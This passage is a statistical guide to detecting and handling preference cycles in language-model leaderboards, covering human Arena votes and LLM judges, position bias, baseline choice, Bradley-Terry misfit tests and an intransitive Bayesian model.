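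To test whether two orders differ by more than chance, we can shuffle the language labels among the votes on each pair, refit the scores and repeat many times. The shuffled groups have as many votes on each pair as the real ones, so any disagreement caused by small numbers of votes will appear in them too. Petrova and colleagues handle small groups differently, by modelling each group's score as the overall score plus an adjustment that stays close to zero unless the votes clearly support a larger one.

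A reader may be able to compare rankings across tasks and periods without the votes, because Arena publishes leaderboards for dozens of categories and has released their full history. However, one prompt can belong to several categories, so two category leaderboards agree partly because they share votes. The 2025 votes can also be split by period at 27 May, when LMArena launched a new interface partway through the collection (LMArena, 2025). Separate networks for individual prompts are not possible, because the same prompt almost never occurs with two different pairs of models (Stanford AIMS Lab, *Arena 140K*).

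Splitting the votes reveals only disagreement that follows the chosen label. If two groups with opposite tastes write the same kinds of prompt in the same language, their votes will still be mixed. Voter identities would help, but the 2025 release doesn't include them. An earlier release from LMSYS (2023), the group that then ran Arena, has 33,000 conversations with an anonymous ID for each user. Even two votes per person can be informative. In the opening example, people who vote for A over B would choose B over C 61% of the time, and people who vote for B over A would do so 46% of the time. If all voters had the same preferences, both figures would be 54%.

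## When language models do the judging

Human votes are slow to collect, so many developers replace the voter with another language model. In an automated arena, a *judge* model reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. AlpacaEval, a widely used example, has 805 prompts, and Arena-Hard-v2.0 has 750. Every model answers every prompt, so developers can avoid the missing pairs and uneven schedules of human arena votes.

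The judge, however, is a possible new source of cycles. Suppose it can't tell three answers, A, B and C, apart and always picks the one it reads first. If it reads A before B, B before C and C before A, its verdicts form a cycle. If it reads A before C instead, they form a perfect order. Both patterns depend only on the order in which the judge reads the answers, and repeating the comparisons in that order would give the same verdicts.

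The coefficient of consistency, which Pokharel and colleagues applied to language models, was originally a test of the judge. Readers of a leaderboard care about the models being ranked, so they first need to rule out the judge as the source of any inconsistency.

### Ties and cycles on single prompts

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for inconsistent verdicts in AlpacaEval, using GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. Those models are now mainly of historical interest, but the design is still useful. The researchers chose four triplets of models with large or small gaps in quality. The judge compared each pair of answers four times, twice in each order. The researchers then averaged the probabilities it gave to one model's answer and counted an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

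With ties allowed, three comparisons have 27 possible outcomes, of which 14 are inconsistent. Two of those 14 are cycles, and the other 12 involve at least one tie, as when A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C. Xu and colleagues also counted inconsistent outcomes without the tie range, in which case almost all of them are cycles. The table gives the percentage of prompts with an inconsistent outcome under each rule.

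| Triplet, strongest model first | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B (both gaps large) | 3.98 | 0.25 | 21.37 | 1.12 |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet (second gap small) | 5.96 | 1.24 | 22.48 | 0.25 |
| Yi 34B, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B (first gap small) | 3.98 | 0.99 | 22.86 | 1.86 |
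| Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 (both gaps small) | 8.45 | 2.86 | 20.87 | 1.99 |

Xu and colleagues found that, however they counted inconsistency, it was most common with GPT-4-Turbo as judge when all three models were closely matched. They also conclude that the weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, is less transitive, but that depends on how ties are counted. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced about as few cycles as GPT-4-Turbo. For comparison, coin tosses would produce cycles on 25% of prompts. GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices depended so heavily on position that averaging the two orders often gave a result near 50%, which is a near-tie rather than a circular preference.

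A second measure uses the margins. For each prompt, Xu and colleagues used the product rule to predict each preference from the other two, then measured the distance between the predicted and observed preferences. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the distance was 0.11 to 0.14, again largest for the closest triplet. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was about 0.26 for all four triplets.

Newer judges show the same split between ties and cycles. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.4 mini, compare school texts and student essays in both orders, and counted a verdict as a tie if it flipped with the order. Cycles made up 0.0% of triads for every judge on both sets of texts, while triads with two ties and one win made up 3.6% to 29.3%. Two ties and one win can be a sensible result, because a judge may miss two small differences but notice their sum.

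Other studies report far more cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of preferences between long answers, reports a rate of 4.7% for GPT-4o and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. The studies use different texts and judges, but the counting rule probably matters too, since counting every flipped verdict as a tie removes many potential cycles.

### What answer position does

In the closest triplet, GPT-4-Turbo kept its preference for all three pairs when the order of the answers was swapped on 217 of the 805 prompts. Only one of those 217 was inconsistent, compared with 67 of the other 588. Xu and colleagues attribute non-transitivity to position bias and to circular criteria in the judge itself. For this triplet, the evidence for circular criteria is a single prompt. The evidence for position bias is also weaker than it looks, because closely matched answers make both flipped preferences and inconsistent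 triplets more likely.

Reducing position bias doesn't necessarily reduce cycles. When GPT-4-Turbo was told to reason before deciding, the number of prompts with three stable preferences rose from 217 to 301, but the number with inconsistent outcomes also rose, from 68 to 153. Without the tie range, that number rose from 23 to 47.

Position effects persist in recent models, and their size varies widely. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, gave 21 judges the same pairs of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, GPT-5.4 was off by 8.3 and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Some of the most biased judges were also very consistent when retested. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was off by 12.5 points but had a test–retest reliability above 0.95.

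A judge that does well on one task may do badly on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by only 4.1 points in that study. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used news summaries, swapping the order of the two summaries changed its choice on 908 pairs. It picked whichever summary came second both times on 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first both times on one.

Showing both orders and averaging is the usual remedy, but it has a side effect that matters for the product rule. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, prove that averaging makes a biased judge look less sensitive to quality. Let D be the probability that the judge picks the first of two equally good answers minus the probability that it picks the second. For nearly equal answers, averaging shrinks the log-odds by a factor of

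1 − D²

A judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time has D = 0.8, so a small lead shrinks to 36% of its true size. Larger leads shrink less. Suppose A is 200 Elo points above B, B is 200 above C, and this judge compares every pair in both orders. The averaged win rates are 61.3% for A over B, 61.3% for B over C and 75.8% for A over C, but the product rule would require 71.5% for A over C. Averaging therefore produces a cyclic remainder even though one score per model describes their quality exactly. It cannot create a cycle here, because a larger lead still gives a higher win rate.

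As an alternative, the same researchers add a position term for each judge to the Bradley-Terry fit. On judgments of MT-bench answers, this moved GPT-4 ahead of Claude-v1 into first place, matching the human votes.

### Ranking against one baseline

Twenty models form 190 pairs, and a twenty-first would add 20 more. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard avoid comparing every pair by comparing each model with one fixed baseline and ranking the models by their win rates against it. If the product rule holds, every baseline gives the same order apart from sampling error. If it fails, the order can depend on the baseline even when the majorities contain no cycle. In the earlier example, A beats B 52% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 75% of the time. B therefore ranks above A when C is the baseline, but A ranks first when the baseline is A or B.

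Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models 20 times, using each model in turn as the baseline and GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20 lists. On average, 61% of the models had the same rank in any two lists. Yet none of the 1,140 triads formed a cycle in the pooled win rates.

Models with similar win rates also change places by chance, so the judge's inconsistency doesn't explain all of this instability. Xu and colleagues show the product rule failing with an example in which GPT-4-Turbo won 50% against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. Under the rule, GPT-4-Turbo should have won 68% against Opus, but it won 72%. With 805 independent wins and losses per pair, that discrepancy would be only about 1.5 standard errors.

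They then compared all 190 pairs, fitted Bradley-Terry scores and checked the ranking against Arena's human ranking:

| Method | Kendall's τ with Arena | Pairs in the wrong order, of 190 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One baseline | 0.632 | 35 |
| Round-robin | 0.684 | 30 |
| One baseline, length-controlled | 0.821 | 17 |
| Round-robin, length-controlled | 0.863 | 13 |

The round-robin corrects four or five pairs, while adjusting for the judge's preference for long answers corrects 17 or 18, so length was a much bigger problem than the choice of baseline. The round-robin also uses far more verdicts per model, which may explain some of its advantage. Xu and colleagues' version with fewer comparisons matches each new model with about log₂ M opponents of similar strength, where M is the number of models already ranked, and agrees with Arena almost as well as the full round-robin.

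A baseline can also produce a poor ranking for a reason unrelated to transitivity. A later study, *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026), tested 22 models as baselines on Arena-Hard-v2.0. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking against Gemma 3 27B had a τ of 0.957 with the full round-robin ranking, which means the two disagreed on the order of about five of 231 pairs. The ranking against o3, the strongest model, had a τ of 0.818 and disagreed on 21 pairs. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts cannot show which of the losers is better. Weak baselines have the opposite problem, so a mid-ranked model works best.

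### Cycles per document

Many prompts can contain a circular triad even when few triads are circular. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) asked four models to compare summaries that eight systems wrote of 30 news articles. Each judge compared every pair three times on each of four criteria. For coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triads were circular, but between 33% and 50% of articles had at least one. For fluency, the share of articles with at least one reached 67%.

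Much of this contrast, which Gupta and Kumar treat as hidden unreliability, follows from the number of triads in each article. Eight summaries form 56 triads, so Llama 3.1 70B's rate of 0.8% means an average of 0.45 cycles per article. If those cycles were scattered at random, about 36% of articles would have at least one, close to the 33% that did. Mistral Small's cycles were more concentrated. At its rate of 4.1%, random scattering would put at least one cycle in about 90% of articles, but only half had one. In its worst article, 17 of the 56 triads were circular. The maximum for eight summaries is 20, so that article's coefficient of consistency was 0.15.

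Three comparisons per pair can't be divided equally between two orders, so position may have added some cycles or hidden others.

They then tested whether removing the cycles would improve the rankings. Besides win rate and Bradley-Terry, they used two methods designed for results that contain cycles. The *Schulze method* compares chains of wins, each as strong as its weakest win. It ranks A above B if the strongest chain from A to B is stronger than the strongest chain from B to A. The *minimum feedback arc set* method picks the order with the fewest upsets, which Slater's measure counts. The table gives Kendall's τ with the human ranking for coherence. The two methods in each column gave identical values.

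| Judge | Win rate or Bradley-Terry | Schulze or minimum feedback arc set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.571 | 0.643 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Mistral Small | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.714 | 0.643 |

With eight systems, a difference of 0.071 is one of the 28 pairs. The methods designed for cycles therefore corrected one pair for Llama and misplaced one for GPT-4o mini. No method helped Mistral, whose order was almost unrelated to the human one, so a judge's verdicts can be made consistent and still be wrong.

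The second half of the study uses *conformal prediction*, which turns a judge's score for one summary into a range that should contain the human score with a chosen probability. The judge scores summaries from 1 to 5, and the researchers use half of the data to measure how far its scores usually are from human ones. If 90% of its scores are within two points of the human score, a 3 becomes the range 1 to 5 and a 5 becomes 3 to 5. The ranges contained the human score as often as intended. On average, they covered about three values for relevance but nearly the whole scale for fluency, where the judges' scores were therefore almost useless.

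Gupta and Kumar also recommend treating a wide range as a warning about an individual article, because wide ranges went with large errors (a rank correlation of 0.58) and different judges had wide ranges on the same articles. But for a given judge and criterion, the width depends only on how close the judge's score is to the end of the scale. So judges that give similar scores will have similar widths, whether or not the article is difficult. Within single criteria, the correlation between width and error was between −0.01 and 0.34.

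### One judge with several orders

Some inconsistency remains no matter how many times a judgment is repeated. As described earlier, Chawla and colleagues found more violations than one score per item could explain. Their items included isotopes and people in the path of a driverless car, not language models, but the same could happen when a model judges answers.

Pooling several prompt wordings could have caused this, so they repeated the test for each of eight combinations of wording and order. The excess remained in every case they list, which is good evidence that wording isn't the cause. Fixing the order is a poorer control for position, because one item in each pair is always shown first. Suppose B is 75 points better than A, C is 75 points better than B, and being shown first is worth 100 points. If the judge reads each pair in alphabetical order, A beats B and B beats C by 25 points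 each, but C beats A by 50. The main test balanced the two orders, so it is better evidence that position isn't responsible.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model switches between several internally consistent orders. They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry rankings, with an allowance for random choices. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, two rankings with a combined weight of 41% placed Denver third by population among 50 US cities, but the ranking with the largest weight placed it 41st. When they held back all the comparisons for some pairs, the mixture usually predicted them at least as well as a single ranking. The gains were largest for isotopes and the driving dilemmas, and small or absent for cities and jokes.

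The mixture doesn't explain all the violations, however. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, three of them involving Gemma 4 31B, the best fit was a single ranking, even though comparison with the null model had ruled out a single score. Something else, such as errors that affect particular pairs, must be producing the violations in those cases.

### Separating the judge from the models

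Repeating a comparison measures only the judge's randomness. We have to swap the order of the answers to detect position bias, and use another judge to detect a preference peculiar to the first. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, did all three with recent models as judges on 4,000 Arena battles between nine systems. They combined the verdicts from the two orders and counted a disagreement as a tie. They ran the whole procedure three times for 500 of the battles.

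| Judge | Same combined verdict in three runs | Same verdict in both orders | τ with human ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.8% | 89.4% | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.5% | 87.6% | 0.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.2% | 83.0% | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 80.7% | 78.5% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 85.8% | 0.89 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite never changed its combined verdict between runs, but swapping the order of the two answers changed its choice in 14% of battles. Claude Opus 5.5 was the least affected by order, but its ranking was further from the human ranking than Haiku's was. This doesn't show that its verdicts were worse, since Arena voters may reward things that a careful judge would not.

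A second judge is most useful when the first is unreliable. On 23 pairs with a clear human winner, Haiku and Flash-Lite each agreed with the voters on 22 and missed the same one. GPT-6 Luna reached a clear verdict on 14 pairs and was right about seven. Haiku gave the same verdict as Luna on eight of those 14, and seven of the eight were right. But two judges can also share a bias. The three cheapest judges, Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite, all disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of the battles where all three chose a winner, compared with an expected 3.5% if their disagreements were independent. Han and Kim point out that unusual votes could produce the same pattern, because each battle has only one voter.

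Judges from the same family as the models they score are a particular risk. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Judges Matters* that judges from four open-weight families favoured answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. A second judge should therefore come from a different family, preferably one that isn't on the leaderboard.

Automated arenas, unlike Arena's human votes, also let us check for cycles on a single prompt, because the judge can compare all three pairs of answers to it. Cycles on single prompts and cycles in the pooled results have different causes. If the judge's verdicts are circular on some prompts but the direction varies, they cancel out in the pooled win rates. If the judge instead ranks the models ABC on coding prompts, BCA on writing and CAB on mathematics, with equal numbers of each, the pooled results form a cycle even though no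 single prompt does, as in Condorcet's paradox. That cycle reflects the judge's view of what each model is good at, and ranking the models separately for each kind of prompt would remove it.

We can sometimes tell which case we have from the pooled rates. If the judge picks a winner every time and is consistent on every prompt, the three win rates around the circle add up to at most 2, as they did for consistent voters. A prompt with a cycle in that direction contributes 3 instead. So if the three pooled rates add up to S, the share of prompts with cycles must be at least S − 2. For example, three rates of 70% add up to 2.1, so the judge's verdicts are circular on at least 10% of prompts. If the sum is 2 or less, this bound doesn't show whether any verdicts are circular, and the prompts have to be checked individually.

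A cycle in the pooled verdicts can still be due to chance. The significance test has to treat each prompt as a unit, because all the verdicts on a prompt depend on the same few answers. In simulations by Liu and colleagues with several judges per prompt, 95% intervals contained the true win rate 94–95% of the time when they grouped verdicts by prompt, but only 83–84% of the time when they didn't.

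Xu and colleagues give an example of a pooled cycle that came from the judging procedure. When they used only one of the four verdicts on each pair of answers, chosen at random, Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi beat Claude 3 Opus, and Opus beat Qwen. The cycle disappeared when they averaged all four verdicts, two for each order of the answers.

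## Running the checks on a leaderboard

Each check depends on choices made in earlier ones, so it helps to run them in a fixed order:

1. Choose the votes, the rule for ties and any groups to compare.
2. Build the majority network and keep the vote counts.
3. Compute Landau's h for the whole board and for the top group.
4. List the sets of models that cycles link.
5. Fit the scores, then compute the cyclic share and the misfit of each pair.
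6. Simulate votes from the fitted scores to see what chance would produce.
7. Repeat the checks for each group of voters or prompts.
8. Decide what to publish.

We can work through these steps with five models, A to E, and 400 votes per pair, with no ties. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. A, B and C each beat D 65% of the time and E 75%, and D beats E 62% of the time.

### Choosing the votes

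The check should use the same votes and the same tie rule as the published scores. When Bakshi and colleagues treated ties as a third outcome, they used the Davidson model. If d is the score of A minus the score of B, then a win for A, a win for B and a tie have probabilities in proportion to

e^(d/2), e^(−d/2) and ν

where ν sets how common ties are. The odds of A winning a decisive vote are then e^d, so the product rule applies to the decisive votes, just as it does if we drop the ties. Counting ties as half wins hardly disturbs the rule for closely matched models, provided that ν is the same for every pair. It matters more on real boards because near-copies tie more often than other models.

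We can also leave out pairs with very few votes. Bakshi and colleagues argue that their minimum of 50 decisive votes doesn't invalidate the fit, because Arena chooses pairs based only on votes already recorded.

We shouldn't select votes by whether they form cycles before testing for cycles. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026) selects them this way to get better rankings. Two language models judged 20 others on the MT-bench questions and four paraphrases of each. In each of eight categories, the researchers kept the 25 of 50 prompts whose verdicts contained the fewest short cycles. With GPT-5 as the judge, this raised the average rank correlation with Arena from about 0.86 to 0.89 and reduced the number of categories in which the Bradley-Terry model probably failed from two to none. The better agreement with Arena is useful,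 although 25 was close to the best cut-off on the same data. The improved fit is not evidence that one score per model describes the judge's verdicts, because the researchers had removed the verdicts most likely to contradict that.

### From vote counts to tiers

The table shows how many of the 400 votes between each pair of models went to the row model over the column model. The majority network has an arrow from the row model to the column model wherever that count is above 200.

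| | A | B | C | D | E | Rivals beaten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 240 | 160 | 260 | 300 | 3 |
| B | 160 | – | 240 | 260 | 300 | 3 |
| C | 240 | 160 | – | 260 | 300 | 3 |
| D | 140 | 140 | 140 | – | 248 | 1 |
| E | 100 | 100 | 100 | 152 | – | 0 |

One of the ten triads is circular, so h is 0.8 for all five models. That triad consists of the top three models, so h for those three alone is 0. Its three arrows are the only ones of the ten that belong to a cycle, so flow hierarchy is 0.7.

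Global reaching centrality is 0.44, compared with 0.63 for five models in perfect order. A, B and C each reach all four other models within two steps, D reaches one and E reaches none. The value is lower because three models share the top position, but the number alone isn't enough to tell which three.

The strongly connected components are {A, B, C}, {D} and {E}, which gives three tiers. The flow hierarchy function in NetworkX also accepts weights. With the winners' vote counts as weights, it returns 0.73 instead of 0.70, because it then measures the share of those votes that lie outside cycles rather than the share of arrows that do.

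If two models are exactly tied, we can draw arrows both ways between them, as Huang, Sun and Yang do, which puts them in the same tier. If pairs are missing and no chain of results connects two components, the network doesn't show which is higher, even if a program lists one of them first.

### Where the scores go wrong

The Bradley-Terry fit gives A, B and C the same score, 107 Elo points above D and 191 above E. Comparing its predictions with the votes shows where it fails:

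| Result | Actual win rate | Predicted win rate | Error in Elo points | Error in standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A over B, B over C, C over A | 60% | 50% | 70 | 4.0 |
| A, B or C over D | 65% | 65.0% | under 1 | under 0.1 |
| A, B or C over E | 75% | 75.0% | under 1 | under 0.1 |
| D over E | 62% | 61.9% | 1 | 0.1 |

The scores are almost perfect for seven of the ten pairs but wrong for the three that matter most to someone choosing a top model. For example, the scores show A and B as tied, although A won 60% of the votes between them.

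The cyclic share of the whole leaderboard is only 9%, because the large margins over D and E make up most of the total. For the top three alone, it is 100%. The errors for individual pairs are therefore more useful than the overall share for deciding which part of the leaderboard to correct.

### Would chance produce this?

We can't answer this question here by counting cycles. A, B and C have equal fitted scores, so about a quarter of the simulated boards contain a cycle among them, however many votes there are. An h of 0.8 would therefore not be unusual.

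The margins are much more informative. For A, B and C alone, the likelihood-ratio statistic compares how probable the votes are under the actual win rates and under the fitted ones:

2 × 3 × 400 × [0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5)] = 48

Fitting one score per model to three pairs leaves one degree of freedom, so the 5% limit is 3.84. The statistic is proportional to the number of votes. With the same win rates and only 40 votes per pair, it would be 4.8, which exceeds the limit for a triad chosen in advance. But five models form ten triads, and if we had searched them all, the corrected limit would be 7.9.

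| Check | 400 votes per pair | 40 votes per pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood-ratio statistic for A, B and C | 48 | 4.8 |
| Same statistic divided by 1.71 | 28 | 2.8 |
| Standard errors by which each win in the cycle exceeds 50% | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Cyclic share of the real board | 9% | 9% |
| Average cyclic share of simulated boards | about 1.3% | about 11% |

The second row allows for votes that aren't independent. Bakshi and colleagues divided their test statistics by the ratio of actual to expected misfit, which was 1.71 in the 2023–24 data and 1.13 in 2025. The correction is cautious because some of the extra variation may be real misfit. With 400 votes per pair, the cycle is still clearly significant after the correction, but with 40, even the test for a single triad is not significant.

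The last two rows show why a cyclic share means little without a simulation. With 40 votes per pair, random error alone would produce a larger cyclic share on average than the real leaderboard has.

Huang, Sun and Yang also compare how well the fitted scores and each pair's own win rate predict votes kept out of the fit, with the win rates calculated from the other votes. If the win rates predict better, the scores are losing information. In the five-model example, this happens once the fit has more than about 50 votes per pair. With fewer votes, the win rates are so noisy that the scores usually predict better, even though they are wrong about A, B and C.

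They combine this check with three others: the overall misfit, the largest error for any pair and the cyclic remainder. One warning means the Bradley-Terry model may be wrong, and two mean it probably is. The rule is convenient, but the warnings aren't independent. In our example, the same three results would trigger all four, so they would not be four separate pieces of evidence.

### Looking for groups behind the cycle

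A significant cycle may come from disagreement between groups of votes, as in Condorcet's paradox. Suppose the votes split equally between coding, writing and mathematics prompts, and these groups rank three models ABC, BCA and CAB respectively. If each group follows a Bradley-Terry model in which voters prefer a model to the next one in their order 89% of the time, then in the pooled votes A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time.

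Such strong preferences would be obvious after splitting the votes by kind of prompt, even with only 133 votes per pair in each group. If every group instead shows the same cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A each about 60% of the time, differences between these kinds of prompt don't explain it.

With 133 votes in a group, a 60% win rate is only 2.3 standard errors above an even split, so part of the cycle may be missing from one group by chance. We should therefore run the label-shuffling test before splitting the board.

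### What to publish

| Results | Reading | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misfit within the range of chance, clear gaps between scores | One score per model is adequate | Publish the board as is |
| Significant misfit, but errors of only a few Elo points | The scores are slightly wrong | Publish the board as is and state the typical error |
| Misfit within the range of chance, but no clear order among close models | There are too few votes to separate them | Collect more votes on those pairs and show a shared rank until then |
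| No significant cycle, but large errors for some pairs | The order may be right, but the odds are wrong | Keep the ranking and print direct head-to-head rates for those pairs |
| A significant cycle that remains after splitting the votes | No order fits these models | Report a tied tier and print the head-to-head rates within it |
| Rankings that differ between groups by more than chance | The scores average over different preferences | Split the board by group |

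More than one row can apply. In the five-model example, if splitting the votes doesn't explain the cycle, the board should list A, B and C as one tier, followed by D and then E. It should also show the three 60% win rates, because "tied" would otherwise suggest that voters are indifferent between A and B. If the split shows that groups rank the models differently, a board for each group or a small portfolio of rankings would be more useful.

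A direct win rate improves on the scores only if it is based on enough votes. In simulations based on Arena data, Bakshi and colleagues compared two ways of estimating how often a new model beats its predecessor or a sibling of another size. One used votes between the two models, and the other estimated the new model's score from the same number of votes against unrelated opponents. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

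| Votes for the new model | Direct win rate | Win rate implied by scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| 300 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 3,000 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

The direct rate is better for any given number of votes. But a leaderboard may have 3,000 votes against other opponents and only 100 between the two models. The direct rate then has the larger error, 4.8 points compared with 2.7, so the leaderboard should also show the direct rate's margin of error. In the five-model example, a 60% win rate from 400 votes has a 95% interval of about 55% to 65%.

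Pokharel and colleagues propose a simpler rule for deciding whether to collect more data from a language-model judge. A researcher has the judge compare every pair in a small sample, such as 435 comparisons for 30 items, and computes the coefficient of consistency. If it is low, more comparisons won't help. If it is high but separate runs produce different rankings, the researcher collects more comparisons. The second case occurred in their simulation with 30 competitors, where the coefficient was high but rankings based on a random 20% of the pairs agreed with each other only moderately (Kendall's τ of about 0.55).

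The first half of the rule doesn't apply to human votes, because closely matched models can have a low h by chance, and more votes would then raise it. A low h is a reason to stop collecting votes only if the simulation shows that chance doesn't explain it.

### A model for real cycles

When a cycle is real, a Bradley-Terry fit can only average over it. Okahara and colleagues offer an alternative, the *Bayesian intransitive Bradley-Terry model*. It keeps one score per model and adds a term Φ for each triad. For five models,

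ln odds(A over B) = s(A) − s(B) + Φ(A,B,C) + Φ(A,B,D) + Φ(A,B,E)

Each Φ changes sign if we reverse the direction around the triad. In our example, equal scores for A, B and C and a single term Φ(A,B,C) = 0.405 reproduce all three 60% win rates.

With this flexibility, the statistical model could match any set of win rates, including their random error. Once redundant terms are removed, five language models have four free scores and six free cyclic terms, a total of ten, one for each pair. To avoid fitting random error, Okahara and colleagues use a *horseshoe prior*, a starting assumption that most cyclic terms are close to zero but a few may be large. The prior shrinks weak cyclic patterns towards zero but leaves a pattern with strong support in the votes almost intact.

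The fitting procedure draws thousands of sets of win rates that are plausible given the votes and the prior. The share of these sets that contain no cycle is the posterior probability that an order exists. This probability is useful because finding no significant cycle does not establish that an order exists.

Okahara and colleagues derive two summaries from the draws. A *blockwise ranking* divides the competitors into as many ordered blocks as the evidence allows, with every member of a higher block credibly beating every member of a lower one. A *dominance graph* shows every credible pairwise result, including those that form cycles. For both, the user chooses what share of the published results may be wrong on average, and the method sets the required certainty to match.

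The blockwise ranking is a more cautious version of the tiers in the majority network. A result of 201 votes to 199 counts as a full arrow in the majority network, but it isn't credible enough to separate two blocks. In our example, with 400 votes per pair, both methods should give the same three tiers because every win between tiers is at least 4.8 standard errors above an even split.

Two sets of animal data show how the model's answer depends on the evidence. In one, nine guanacos had 503 contests, about 14 per pair, and the posterior probability of an order was 0.63. The only male ranked last at every level of certainty at which the model separated any animals, but the ranking among the females had little support and changed with the prior. If a leaderboard produced a result like this, the right response would be to collect more votes.

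Ten canaries had 10,693 fights, about 238 per pair, and every draw contained a cycle. With an allowed error of 0.1%, the blockwise ranking put all ten birds in one block, while the dominance graph still showed many clear results. Okahara and colleagues used a version of the model that includes known facts about each pair of birds. Males usually beat females, but females tended to beat their own mates. These two facts explained about a third of the cyclic part. A comparable fact about language models might be the difference in release date between two models from the same lab.

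In simulations with strong cycles, ten competitors and 20 contests per pair, the model's 95% intervals contained the true log-odds 93% of the time, compared with 36% for a Bayesian version of the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The test was favourable to the first model because the simulated data came from a closely related one, but it still shows how misleading the narrow intervals around single scores can be when cycles are real.

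The model is better suited to the top of a leaderboard than to the whole leaderboard. Fitting it took about 1.3 seconds for ten competitors and 92 seconds for 30. At that rate of growth, fitting it to 129 language models would take about seven hours, and probably longer, because the slowest step takes a growing share of the time as competitors are added. The model also leaves out ties and assumes that votes are independent.

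Missing pairs are a more basic limitation, because results from other pairs don't determine the cyclic part of a pair that was never compared. In simulations with 20 competitors and half of the pairs missing, the 95% intervals for the missing pairs averaged about 610 Elo points wide. If two leading models have never been compared, the best remedy is to collect votes comparing them.
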